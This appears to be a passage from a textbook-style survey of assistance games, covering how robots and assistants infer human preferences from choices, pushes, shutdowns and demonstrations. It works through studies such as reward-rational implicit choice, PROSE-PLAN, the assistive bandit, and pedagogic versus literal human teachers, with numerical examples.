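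An agent that planned perfectly in an assistance game would already take actions to gather information wherever they help, but perfect planning is rarely feasible, so designers sometimes add a bonus for information. In *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni had a robot and a human partner clear objects from a shared workspace. The partner preferred to handle some kinds of object herself, and the robot had to learn which. It scored each action by adding the expected team reward to the information it would gain if she responded with her most informative move.

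In simulation, the bonus lowered the reward in the first round, when the robot sometimes did nothing, and the robot did not perform significantly better with the bonus than without it. In a pilot with five people, teams using the bonus reached 86% of the best possible reward in the last round, against 72% without it, but five people are too few to settle whether the bonus helps. The bonus was also optimistic, because it was calculated from the most revealing move the partner could make rather than the move she was likely to make.

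### Assistants that learn to look for information

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two neural networks together, a principal and an assistant, on a five-by-five grid containing ten objects of two kinds. Only the principal, which stood in for a person, was told which kind to collect. Both networks earned +1 when either picked up an object of the right kind and −1 for the wrong kind, and the assistant received no bonus beyond this. Each game lasted ten moves. The assistant was not shown the score during play, so it had to learn which kind to collect from the principal's movements.

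| Who plays | Average score when the principal moves freely | Average score when each of its moves costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Principal and an assistant without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Principal and assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Principal and an assistant that knows what to collect | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When moving was expensive, the assistant earned 3.2 of the 3.6 points. It could even draw conclusions from the principal staying still.

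Other versions of the game made information harder to get. When each player could see only the neighbouring squares, the assistant followed the principal until the principal made an informative move, then went off to collect objects alone. In another version there was a single object in an L-shaped corridor, and in half of the games the assistant already knew whether to collect it. The principal was penalised for every move, so it had little reason to volunteer the information. An uncertain assistant learned to ask by stepping into the principal's view. The principal learned to answer by going to look at the object and moving one square closer only if the assistant should collect it.

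Ten people then took the principal's place, each playing 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 with help and 3.8 alone, while two networks that had trained together averaged 4.6. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant inferred the wrong kind of object. Without those games, the average with help was 4.7, so the assistants coordinated well with people when they inferred the right kind. Woodward and colleagues attribute the errors to habits the networks had developed with each other, like the private conventions about lava in an earlier example. They suggest training each assistant with many different partners.

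### Reading a push, a stop or a remark

To learn from a person's reaction, an agent has to know what the reaction means. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats every reaction as a choice from a set of options. It also uses a *grounding* ψ to translate each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a path across a room but not a shove or a sentence.

| What the person does | What she could have done instead | The behaviour her choice stands for |
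|---|---|---|
| Prefers one path to another | Preferred the other | The path she picked |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it differently or left it alone | The robot's path, bent smoothly by the push |
| Switches the robot off | Let it continue | What it had done so far, followed by standing still |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Given another instruction | Any path that stays off the rug, with all such paths equally likely |
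| Scolds the robot | Praised it | Whatever she had expected it to do |
| Has kept a carpet pristine | Left the room in some other state | Any past behaviour of hers that would have left the room this way |

The agent then applies the Boltzmann model, scoring each option c by R(ψ(c); θ), the reward of the behaviour it stands for.

Suppose a robot is carrying coffee across a desk, on a path that passes over a laptop. It thinks it 20% likely that the person wants to protect the laptop and 80% likely that she cares only about speed. She can leave the arm alone, give it a small push or give it a large one:

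| | Leave it alone | Small push | Large push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resulting path | Over the laptop | Over its edge | Clear of it, but slower |
| Reward if she wants to protect the laptop | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward if she cares only about speed | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With β = 1, someone protecting the laptop gives a large push with probability e² / (1 + e + e²), about 0.67. Someone who cares only about speed does so with probability 0.09. After a large push, the robot's belief that she is protecting the laptop is

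(0.20 × 0.67) / (0.20 × 0.67 + 0.80 × 0.09) ≈ 0.65.

A small push has a probability of 0.24 in both cases, so it leaves the belief at 20%.

### When the agent assumes the wrong options

Now suppose the arm is stiff and a small push is the most she can manage. What the robot should conclude from that push has changed, but it may not know this:

| Options the robot assumes she had | Belief that she is protecting the laptop, after a small push |
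|---|---|
| Leave it alone or push a little (correct) | 40% |
| Leave it alone, push a little or push a lot | 20% |
| Push a little or push a lot | 8% |

In the last row, the robot compares her push only with other pushes, not with doing nothing, so it takes her effort to save the laptop as a sign that she doesn't mind the coffee passing over it.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shop with two packs of peanuts. A shopper buys the expensive one in flashy packaging because it is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

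Freedman and colleagues used four simulated grids containing lava to measure regret, which was how much worse a robot did when it assumed the wrong set of options for the person than when it knew the right one. Average regret was close to zero when both the real and assumed sets included the best option. It was 0.04 when the robot's set was too small and −0.04 when it was too large. These figures are equal and opposite because swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain, or the reverse. They prove that such errors cancel out when the person would give the same feedback from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one.

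Regret was higher when the best option was one the robot wrongly believed the person could choose. It averaged 0.23 if the robot's set also contained everything the person could really do. If each set contained something the other lacked, as in the last row of the laptop table, regret averaged 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7. Her feedback can then be the worst option in the robot's set, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what she wants.

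Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large set. In the laptop example, the larger set leaves the robot ignorant but does not mislead it. However, they drew most of the sets at random, and people's blind spots are not random. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person had also considered one that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava. That one extra path caused a regret of 0.67, so a larger set is not always safe. If the person does something outside the set, the robot can at least detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

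The options also include other kinds of feedback. If the person can either correct the robot's path or switch it off, switching it off suggests that no correction would have been good enough. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* tested this in a grid where every available correction still led through lava. A robot that took the unused corrections into account became more certain that lava was bad and made better decisions in new grids. The advantage grew as the simulated person got better at choosing between kinds of feedback, and disappeared when she chose at random.

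### Proposals that a person can judge

Many assistants work by proposing a change, such as an edit to a document or a program, which the user accepts or rejects. A rejection is ambiguous. The user may dislike the edit, or it may be too long to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model both reasons at once:

P(accept) = σ(κ · [ΔV − ρ · g(d)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

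ΔV is how much the user would gain from the change. The distance d measures how far the proposal departs from the current state, and g(d) converts that distance into effort. ρ is how strongly the effort discourages her, and κ is how decisively she responds. The formula is a Boltzmann choice between yes and no, with a bias towards no that grows with the size of the change.

The assistant does not know ρ, and its proposals can help it find out. For a proposal that the user accepts with probability p, the information her answer gives about ρ is κ² · g(d)² · p(1 − p). This quantity, called Fisher information, measures how sharply the likelihood of an answer depends on ρ. A tiny edit reveals little because hardly any user would find it hard to check, and a huge one reveals little because nearly everyone would reject it. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the gain equals the distance, the effort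 is the distance squared, ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1. The formulas then give:

| Distance and gain | Chance that she accepts | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |

The most informative proposal is one the person will probably reject. Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model, provided that effort eventually outgrows the gain. An assistant that only tries to get its proposals accepted will therefore miss useful evidence.

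Their planner, PROSE-PLAN, allows for what an answer would teach it by looking two proposals ahead. For each possible first proposal, it works out what it would believe after a yes and after a no, finds the best second proposal in each case, and averages the value of the final result. They tested it on simulated users with two tasks:

- In the corridor task, the user wants to reach the end of one of four branches that start from a shared corridor. The assistant doesn't know which branch, and it gets five proposals.
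- In the probe task, there are two goals, one worth 5 to the user and the other worth 4. On the way to each goal is a halfway point, worth 1 on the path to her preferred goal and −3 on the other. The assistant gets two proposals.

| Assistant | Success in the corridor task | Success in the probe task |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores effort and proposes the state that looks most valuable | 0% | not tested |
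| Looks one step ahead, using a typical user's ρ and κ | 20% | not tested |
| Looks one step ahead, learning this user's ρ and κ | 21.5% | 55% |
| Looks two steps ahead, but ignores what the first answer would teach | 76.5% | 55.5% |
| PROSE-PLAN | 51.5% | 81.5% |
| Looks two steps ahead and already knows the user | 99% | 99.5% |

In the corridor, the one-step assistants kept proposing jumps to the end of a branch, and users rejected more than nine in ten of their first four proposals. These users found large changes hard to assess, but they could judge the shorter steps that PROSE-PLAN offered. When changes were easier to judge, the one-step assistants did as well as PROSE-PLAN or better.

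The simpler two-step planner beat PROSE-PLAN in the corridor by 25 percentage points. It still learned from each real answer but did not plan for that learning in advance. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to ordinary proposals in this task already producing informative answers. This explains why planning to learn was unnecessary, but not why it did so much worse.

The probe task was designed to reward such planning. The other assistants proposed a goal at once, and users often accepted the wrong one because it was still worth 4. Switching to the right goal was then too large a change for them to accept. PROSE-PLAN always proposed a halfway point first and used the answer to choose the goal. Users benefited less than one might expect from the success rates, since the average value of the final result rose only from 4.53 to 4.73.

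All the users responded according to the kind of model the planner assumed. Distance is also a rough measure of effort, because renaming a variable in fifty files can be easier to check than changing one line that many parts of a program depend on. Zhu and colleagues see learning a better measure for each kind of task as a key next step.

### When the person is still finding out what she likes

So far, the person has known what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent helping someone who doesn't know what she wants. For example, she might request one of four coffees each morning, and the robot can make that coffee or a different one. She finds out whether she likes the coffee she gets, but the robot sees only her requests.

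If she already knew her favourite and only sometimes asked for another by mistake, the robot could make whatever she requested most often. This can fail badly while she is still learning. An unlucky first cup may put her off the coffee she would have come to like best. She requests another, the robot takes her requests as a settled preference, and neither of them tries the better one again. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can get stuck this way permanently.

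They also trained robots to help simulated people over 50 rounds. The table gives the change in the total number of successes compared with no help:

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot models her learning correctly | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| The best option so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success and switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
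| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| An optimistic rule that researchers use to model human choices | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| The Gittins index, a near-optimal rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed that the person already knew her own preferences, its help was worse than no help in every case but one. Even a robot with the right model slightly hindered the near-optimal learner, because the robot's training was only approximate.

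The person who repeats successes and switches after failures does poorly alone, since she never settles on the best option. But she is easy to help, because the robot can infer from each request exactly how the last cup went. With the robot's help, her regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner. In general, the robots did better with people whose choices revealed more about which option was best.

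In another version, the robot could choose an option or let the person choose. It learned to try the options first so that she could find out what they were like, then watch what she chose, and finally keep to the option that seemed best. Its early actions helped it learn indirectly, by giving her the experience that made her later choices informative.

The right strategy depends on how real people learn, but all the people in these experiments were simulated. Assuming the wrong model of learning also sometimes did harm, although assuming the first rule in the table helped even when the simulated people learned by one of the next three.

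### What the agent's behaviour shows its teacher

The person also gets information from the agent and uses it to decide what to show or say next. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that puts away dishes and has learned to stack them but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might ask the person to choose between a low path that ends with the dishes stacked and a high path that leaves them unstacked. The choice gives the robot a clear answer about height, but the person may conclude that the robot still hasn't learned to stack and waste time teaching it again.

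The robot could instead show two paths that both stack the dishes while moving up and down in different ways. This makes it clear what the robot does and doesn't know, but if both paths have the same average height, her answer tells it nothing. Habibian and colleagues therefore choose the question with the highest value of

information gain + λ · b_H(z*).

Here z* summarises what the robot has learned and how sure it is about each feature. b_H(z*) is the probability the person would assign to that summary after seeing the question, and λ sets how much this matters. The model assumes that she looks at the last few questions and infers that the robot is unsure about whatever varies between the options. For the dishes, a good compromise is a question that shows one path that stays low and another that starts high, both ending with the dishes stacked. As the robot learns, the information left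 to gain shrinks towards zero, so its questions increasingly serve to show the person what it knows.

In an online study, 50 people watched questions that the robot had chosen only to reveal what it knew, and they correctly judged which of three preferences it was still unsure about. In simulations and in-person studies, the robot also asked questions chosen both to reveal its knowledge and to gather information. It learned as quickly from these as from questions chosen only to gather information, and they kept people informed about its progress. People learned no more about the robot's progress from the purely information-gathering questions than from random ones.

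A robot can also display its belief directly, which changes how people control it. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, studied robot arms that people partly control with a gamepad. When the robot displayed the probability it gave to each possible goal, people gave it less input, both online (25 participants) and in person (10). The researchers conclude that people let the robot act when it is right and intervene more when it is wrong, but the input totals they report do not separate the two cases.

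A robot will misread this behaviour if its learning rule was designed for people who cannot see its belief. Hoegerman and colleagues changed their rule so that it penalises effort towards a goal more heavily when the robot already believes more strongly in that goal. Suppose the display shows an 80% probability that the person wants a fork and 20% that she wants a spoon lying in the same direction, and she pushes the arm one unit towards both. Under the old rule, belief in the fork stays at 80% because the push fits both goals equally well. Under the new rule with β = 1, it falls to 69%, because someone who wanted the fork could have relaxed and let the robot continue. If she does let go, the robot gradually takes more control.

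Twelve people then used the arm to fetch seasoning, a drink and cutlery. They needed the least input when the robot both displayed its belief and used the new rule, and they rated that version highest for control, assistance, prediction and adaptation.

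## When a person should teach instead of simply acting

A person who knows that an agent is learning from her can choose her actions partly to teach it and partly to get the task done. Sometimes doing the task as well as possible is the wrong choice, even if the agent expects her to do that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this with a small game about office supplies.

### The paperclips-and-staples game

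A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only she knows θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and the robot starts out treating every value as equally likely. She moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches her, then works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

An expert who thought only about her own turn would make two of whichever item she preferred. She would have no reason to make one of each unless θ was exactly ½. Suppose the robot assumes she is this kind of expert. If she makes two staples, it learns only that θ is below ½. It will get no more evidence, so its best plan is to act on the average of the values it still considers possible, which is ¼. At θ = ¼, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples.

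Now suppose that θ is really 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more:

| She makes | Worth to her now | What the robot infers | The robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is below ½ | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is ½ | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | θ is above ½ | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

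Making one of each costs her 0.02 on her own turn and gains her 4.10 on the robot's.

The same comparison shows who else should do this. A paperclip and a staple together are worth θ + (1 − θ) = 1, so making one of each always leads to a total of 51. Making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ). The two are equal when

92(1 − θ) = 51, or θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

By symmetry, making two paperclips is better when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. She should therefore make one of each when θ is in [41/92, 51/92].

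The lesson works even though it leaves the robot with a slightly false belief. The robot thinks θ is exactly ½, which is off by 0.01. If she had made two staples, its average estimate would have been off by 0.24. A robot that knew she was teaching would infer only that θ lay somewhere in the interval. Its average estimate would still be ½, so it would still make 50 of each, and neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

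Most people in this game should just make what they like. If θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, only 11% of people fall in the teaching interval, and teaching raises the average total from 69 to about 69.27. Even a robot that could read θ directly would raise it only to 69.28, so teaching provides nearly all the gain that perfect knowledge could.

### What the theorem says

The theorem concerns *apprenticeship games*, in which the person and robot take turns during a learning phase and the robot then acts alone. Write π^E for the policy of an expert who maximises her immediate reward, and br(π) for the best response to a policy π. There are apprenticeship games in which

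br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E.

The inner br is the robot's best response to an expert. The robot infers θ by inverse reinforcement learning and acts on the average of its estimate. The outer br is the person's best response to that robot. If the two sides of the formula were always equal, she would never have a reason to stop behaving like an expert. In the office-supply game she has a reason at θ = 0.49, which proves that the two sides can differ.

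This result shows only that expert behaviour can be a poor lesson. It also assumes that the person knows θ, knows how the robot learns, and cares about what it will do later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still warn designers to expect experienced users to optimise their demonstrations for fast learning instead of immediate reward. If a robot is built on the expert assumption, its users therefore have a reason to violate it.

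### Weighing the lesson against its cost

The general rule is to teach when the later gain from a better-informed agent exceeds the present loss. If the robot will act for n rounds after the lesson, she should teach when

Σ γᵗ · (V_taught − V_untaught) > C,

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to n. V_taught is what the robot's work in a round would be worth to her after the lesson, V_untaught is what it would be worth after ordinary behaviour, and C is what the lesson costs her now. As before, γ is the discount factor.

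A person's decision about whether to teach mirrors an agent's decision about whether to ask a question. The agent has to average over the answers it might hear. The person already knows the answer, but she has to predict how the agent will interpret her actions.

A longer horizon and a more productive robot have the same effect on this rule. In the office-supply game, ten equal batches count the same as one batch ten times the size, if she does not discount later ones. Changing the robot's total output changes the teaching interval as follows:

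| Robot's later output, compared with the original game | Values of θ at which she should make one of each | Share of people who should teach |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.483 to 0.517 | 3.4% |
| One tenth | 0.455 to 0.545 | 9.1% |
| The same | 0.446 to 0.554 | 10.9% |
| Ten times | 0.445 to 0.555 | 11.1% |
| Unlimited | 0.444 to 0.556 | 11.1% |

If the robot will do nothing afterwards, she has no reason to teach. The top row also describes someone who makes 200 items herself before the robot makes its 90, so a demonstration is a large part of the work.

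The interval stops growing at 4/9 and 5/9 because a lesson is useful only if it changes what the robot does. Beyond those points, even a robot that knew θ would make 90 of one item, and it will do that anyway after watching her make two of that item. Just inside them, the lesson would improve the robot's choice, but she would gain less from that than she would lose by teaching. At θ = 0.445, she would gain 0.05 if the robot made 50 of each instead of 90 staples, but she would lose 0.11 by making one of each herself instead of two staples.

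The robot's starting beliefs can remove the reason to teach. Suppose it starts out knowing that θ lies between 0.45 and 0.55. If she makes two staples, its average estimate of θ becomes 0.475. It then values 90 staples at 47.25 and 50 of each at 50, so it makes 50 of each without being taught to. With θ = 0.49, she should therefore make the two staples and gain the extra 0.02. Teaching is also pointless if the robot is certain of a wrong value, such as θ = 0.3, because nothing she does will change its estimate.

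The same reasoning applies in the kitchen. Suppose showing the robot the backup coffee takes a minute and saves five minutes each time the jar runs out. The lesson is worthwhile if she expects the jar to run out more than 0.2 times on average. The jar will almost certainly run out at home, but is unlikely to in a holiday flat that she leaves tomorrow. If the robot would find the cupboard just as quickly by itself, she should simply make her coffee.

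One lesson is not enough if her preferences keep changing. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, θ can be different every round, so each of her actions has to both earn reward and signal what she wants that round. Their bound on the pair's losses grows with the number of times she changes the code that links her preferences to her actions, because the assistant has to learn each new code. Their method therefore has her change it rarely, while the assistant adapts quickly. A person who finds a slightly better way to signal may therefore lose less by keeping the old one.

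### Lessons that cost nothing

In some tasks, several actions are equally good, and a person can teach by choosing among them. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, a block at the side fits both shapes but a block on top fits only shape B, so placing a block on top shows that the person wants shape B.

The ambiguity disappears if each player thinks a little further about the other:

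1. A robot that assumes she is building alone becomes certain of B after a block on top, but remains unsure after a block at the side.
2. A person who wants B expects this and puts her block on top, since the robot is then less likely to get its own move wrong.
3. A robot that expects her to reason in this way takes a block at the side as proof that she wants A.

Both shapes still get finished in the fewest possible moves, so the teaching doesn't slow the task. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this zero-cost pedagogy. They prove that if such reasoning gives every goal its own signal, and no signal worsens task performance, one round of it produces an optimal pair of strategies. In the example, it works however low the probability the robot first assigned to A, as long as it wasn't zero.

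The result assumes that the person chooses almost perfectly. If the robot initially assigns A a low probability, she may have to be extremely reliable for the signal to be clear. The result also requires the robot to take the third step. The office-supply robot learned from her lesson even though it treated her as an ordinary expert, but a robot this simple can miss the signal in the block-building example.

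### Computing a teaching demonstration

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solved the office-supply game by checking every option, which is impossible when a demonstration has many steps. For larger problems, they give an approximate method. It applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights θ, and the robot looks for a reward function that would produce the same feature totals as the demonstration.

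The method first works out φ_θ, the feature totals that the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her true preferences. It then chooses the demonstration τ that maximises

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature totals in the demonstration, so the first term is the reward she earns while giving it. The second term penalizes the gap between what the robot sees and what it would need to see to infer θ correctly. η controls how much teaching matters, and at η = 0 she gives an ordinary expert demonstration.

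For example, suppose there are two good squares on a grid. Each step spent on square A is worth 1 and each step on square B is worth 0.8. She has ten steps, and moving between the squares takes no time. A robot that treats each step as a separate Boltzmann choice with β = 2 would expect someone with these preferences to spend about six steps on A and four on B. With η = 0.05, her options compare as follows:

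| Steps on A and B | Reward | Squared gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10.0 | 32 | 8.4 |
| 8 and 2 | 9.6 | 8 | 9.2 |
| 7 and 3 | 9.4 | 2 | 9.3 |
| 6 and 4 | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 |

The expert demonstration earns the most but would lead the robot to conclude that B is far worse than A. The best compromise spends three steps on B, enough to show that B is nearly as good.

The method uses the squared gap in place of regret, the reward that the robot would later lose by acting on a wrong estimate of θ, because calculating regret for every possible demonstration would take too long. The method also differs from work on finding the smallest set of examples that teaches a task, which aims only for efficient learning.

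Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task. For the first half of the time, a robot watched as a simulated person steered it around a grid. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. Each feature measured closeness to its own point on the grid, and the true weights could be positive or negative. They drew 500 sets of weights at random, tried the task with 3 features and with 10, and gave both kinds of demonstration for each set. They fixed η in advance by cross-validation.

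In one example with two areas of high reward, an expert who simply acted went straight to the better area and stayed there, so the robot learned where the most reward was but little else. When demonstrating to teach, the expert visited both areas. This helps a robot that may start anywhere, since the second-best area may be much closer.

Teaching demonstrations did better on all three measures the researchers used. The F statistic, which compares the effect of the demonstrations with the unexplained variation in the results, was above 962 each time. A value that large rules out chance but does not show the size of the effect, which the averages do (lower is better):

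| Measure | 3 features: expert | 3 features: teaching | 10 features: expert | 10 features: teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference between the behaviour implied by the true and inferred rewards | 5.5 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between the true and inferred rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With 10 features, regret fell by almost three quarters, even though the inferred rewards were barely closer to the true ones. The demonstration seems to have taught the robot mainly what it needed to choose where to go.

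The test favoured teaching in two ways. All three measures cover only what the robot learned, so they leave out the reward the person gave up during her demonstration. The simulated person also knew exactly which learning algorithm the robot used, which few real teachers would know.

### Why the robot should expect some mistakes

A follow-up experiment varied β, which sets how reliably the robot expects the person to choose well. Regret after teaching demonstrations was lowest at intermediate values. The two-square example shows why. The table gives the number of steps out of ten that the robot would expect her to spend on B:

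| β the robot assumes | If B is worth 0.8 | If B is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

At β = 0, the robot expects her to act randomly whatever she wants, so it learns nothing from her actions. At β = 20, it expects her to stay on A in both cases. She cannot spend a fifth of a step on B, so she has no good way to show that B is worth 0.8. At β = 2, the robot expects different behaviour in the two cases, so her actions can show how much she values B.

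In this experiment, β affects how much a demonstration can express. The best value for a robot that someone is teaching may differ from the one that best describes her everyday behaviour, so a robot that uses a single β for both her teaching and her everyday behaviour may misread one of them.

### Teaching in the recipe task

In the navigation task, the person finished teaching before the robot began to work. In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, teaching and work happen at the same time, because the robot has to work out which meal the person wants while the two of them prepare it. A sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread. Tomato soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomato. Each player can prepare one portion per turn or wait, and they earn a reward only if they make the right meal.

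The robot begins with meat. A person who ignored the robot's need to learn would be equally happy to start with any of the three ingredients for soup, or with meat or bread for a sandwich. If she picks at random among these and makes bread, a robot that began with no idea which meal she wanted will put the chance of a sandwich at only

(½) / (½ + ⅓) = 60%.

In the optimal solution to the assistance game, the person prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting uses up her turn and achieves nothing by itself. But the robot knows that she would have prepared tomatoes for soup, so it can be certain she wants a sandwich and start making it.

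Malik and colleagues then tested what happens when the person makes mistakes or the robot has the wrong model of her. With three ingredients and four recipes, the pair made the right meal this often:

| How the simulated person behaved | Robot expected teaching, no mistakes | Robot expected teaching, some mistakes | Robot expected no teaching, no mistakes | Robot expected no teaching, some mistakes | Average |
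|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught, no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Taught, some mistakes | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Did not teach, no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Did not teach, some mistakes | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

Success depended much more on whether the person taught than on whether the robot expected her to. Mistakes also did less harm when she taught, lowering average success by 3 percentage points instead of 29. A larger test, with several levels of error and some people biased towards waiting, showed the same overall pattern.

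Like the navigation experiment, these tests used simulated people, so they show how much teaching could help but not whether anyone would do it. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. Participants were told that one was a "student" that expected teaching and the other was an "observer" that did not. The robots did about equally well with two, three or four possible recipes, but the student was much more successful with five. Ten participants preferred the student. Most participants had technical backgrounds, and each meal took only two turns, which may have made it easier to plan a helpful signal.

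Larger assistance games have since replaced the calculated teacher with models of real people. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on 18 recorded Minecraft sessions, half of them with a human helper. A model trained on the sessions with a helper predicted the actions of people who had a helper slightly better than a model trained on people building alone, with a cross entropy of 2.06 against 2.15. People may therefore act a little differently when they have help, although they could have been dividing up the work rather than teaching. *Showing versus Doing* found in two experiments that people do change their demonstrations when their task is explicitly to teach.

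## How people teach and how a learner should interpret them

A cook who washes her hands after touching raw chicken may do it more slowly and visibly when a beginner is watching than when she is alone, so that the beginner learns to keep raw meat away from other food. The example comes from *Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 conference paper in which Mark Ho and colleagues modelled how people teach by demonstration and tested the model on human teachers.

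### A model of showing

The model builds a teacher out of a learner, and the learner out of someone who is only doing the task:

1. Someone who is only doing the task follows the Boltzmann model. This gives each path j a probability P_doing(j | R) under the reward function R.
2. A learner who watches her assumes that she is only doing the task, and uses Bayes' rule to work out P_learner(R | j), its belief in each reward function after seeing the path.
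3. A teacher chooses her path by how strongly it would convince this learner of the true R:

P_showing(j | R) = P_learner(R | j)^α / Σ P_learner(R | j′)^α,

where the sum runs over all the paths j′ she could take. At α = 0 she picks a path at random. As α grows, she comes closer to always picking the most convincing one.

The examples in a good lesson have to fit the idea being taught and also distinguish it from other ideas the learner might infer. Ho and colleagues give the example of teaching someone what an even number is. The lists "2, 2, 2" and "2, 18, 202" both contain only even numbers, but a beginner who saw the first would probably think the rule was "the number 2".

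The same reasoning applies to movement. Suppose a woman stands in the middle of one side of a kitchen and wants something from a cupboard in the far left corner. Another cupboard is in the far right corner. She can step left and then forward, or forward and then left, and if she is only fetching something she takes each path 47.5% of the time. Someone who wants the right-hand cupboard ends up at the left one by mistake 5% of the time, and four out of five of those mistakes begin with a step forward. If the learner starts out with no idea which cupboard she wants, the formulas give:

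| Path to the left cupboard | Learner's belief that she wants the left cupboard | Chance that a teacher takes it, α = 1 | Chance that a teacher takes it, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then forward | 98% | 49% | 77% |
| Forward, then left | 92% | 46% | 23% |

Suppose a teacher wants to show a learner which of two cupboards to go to, and two paths to that cupboard are equally short. Stepping left first lets the learner rule out the other cupboard sooner. Ho and colleagues showed that a teacher prefers the path that someone going to the other cupboard would be less likely to take.

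### What people did when asked to teach

In one experiment, sixty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, moved around a grid with three possible goals. (One person was excluded because of missing data.) Everyone knew which goal held the reward. Some people earned a bonus for reaching it, while others earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after watching them.

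For two of the goals, one path revealed the destination better than the other. People who were showing took that path in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task. Those who were showing favored the more revealing path even though anyone watching would have seen them reach the goal. The model predicted no difference between the groups for the third goal, but people who were showing swerved more often on the way there, perhaps to suggest that they were heading straight for it.

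A second experiment recruited sixty people, 58 of whom had complete data. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and cyan could each be safe or lose the player 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. Everyone earned points for their own moves, and people who were showing also earned whatever a partner won by applying the lesson to a different grid.

| Average behaviour | Doing | Showing |
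|---|---|---|
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |

People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while people who were demonstrating it took winding routes through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. Walking in circles on purple tiles doesn't bring a person closer to the goal, but it makes clear that purple is safe. The teaching model fitted these loops better than a model of efficient planning with random errors, so they were not just careless play.

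The two groups earned about the same number of points, so teaching lowered the teachers' scores by almost nothing. The experiment therefore shows that people will take a detour to teach, but not how much reward they would give up to do so. The teachers were also told to teach and paid for it, while the users of a household robot may not be.

Ho and colleagues then gave the demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning method, which assumes that the person is only doing the task. The method recovered the true rewards more accurately when people were showing the task than when they were just doing it. A learner can therefore benefit from being taught even if it isn't designed to recognize teaching.

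### When a learner expects a lesson

A learner that knows a person is teaching can draw stronger conclusions from her behaviour. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examined what happens when the learner is wrong about whether she is teaching. They call a person *literal* if she simply does the task and *pedagogic* if she chooses her behaviour to teach. A literal robot assumes a literal person, and a pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic one.

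In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. It starts out thinking that both answers are equally likely. If the grass is fine, a literal person takes either route half the time. If it isn't, she always takes the pavement. The robot sees her take the pavement, and a literal robot's belief that the grass is fine becomes

(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3.

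A person who is teaching would always walk on the grass if it were fine, because that is the only way to show that it is. A robot that assumes she is teaching and sees her on the pavement therefore gives "grass is fine" a probability of 0. If she was just walking home, that conclusion is far too strong.

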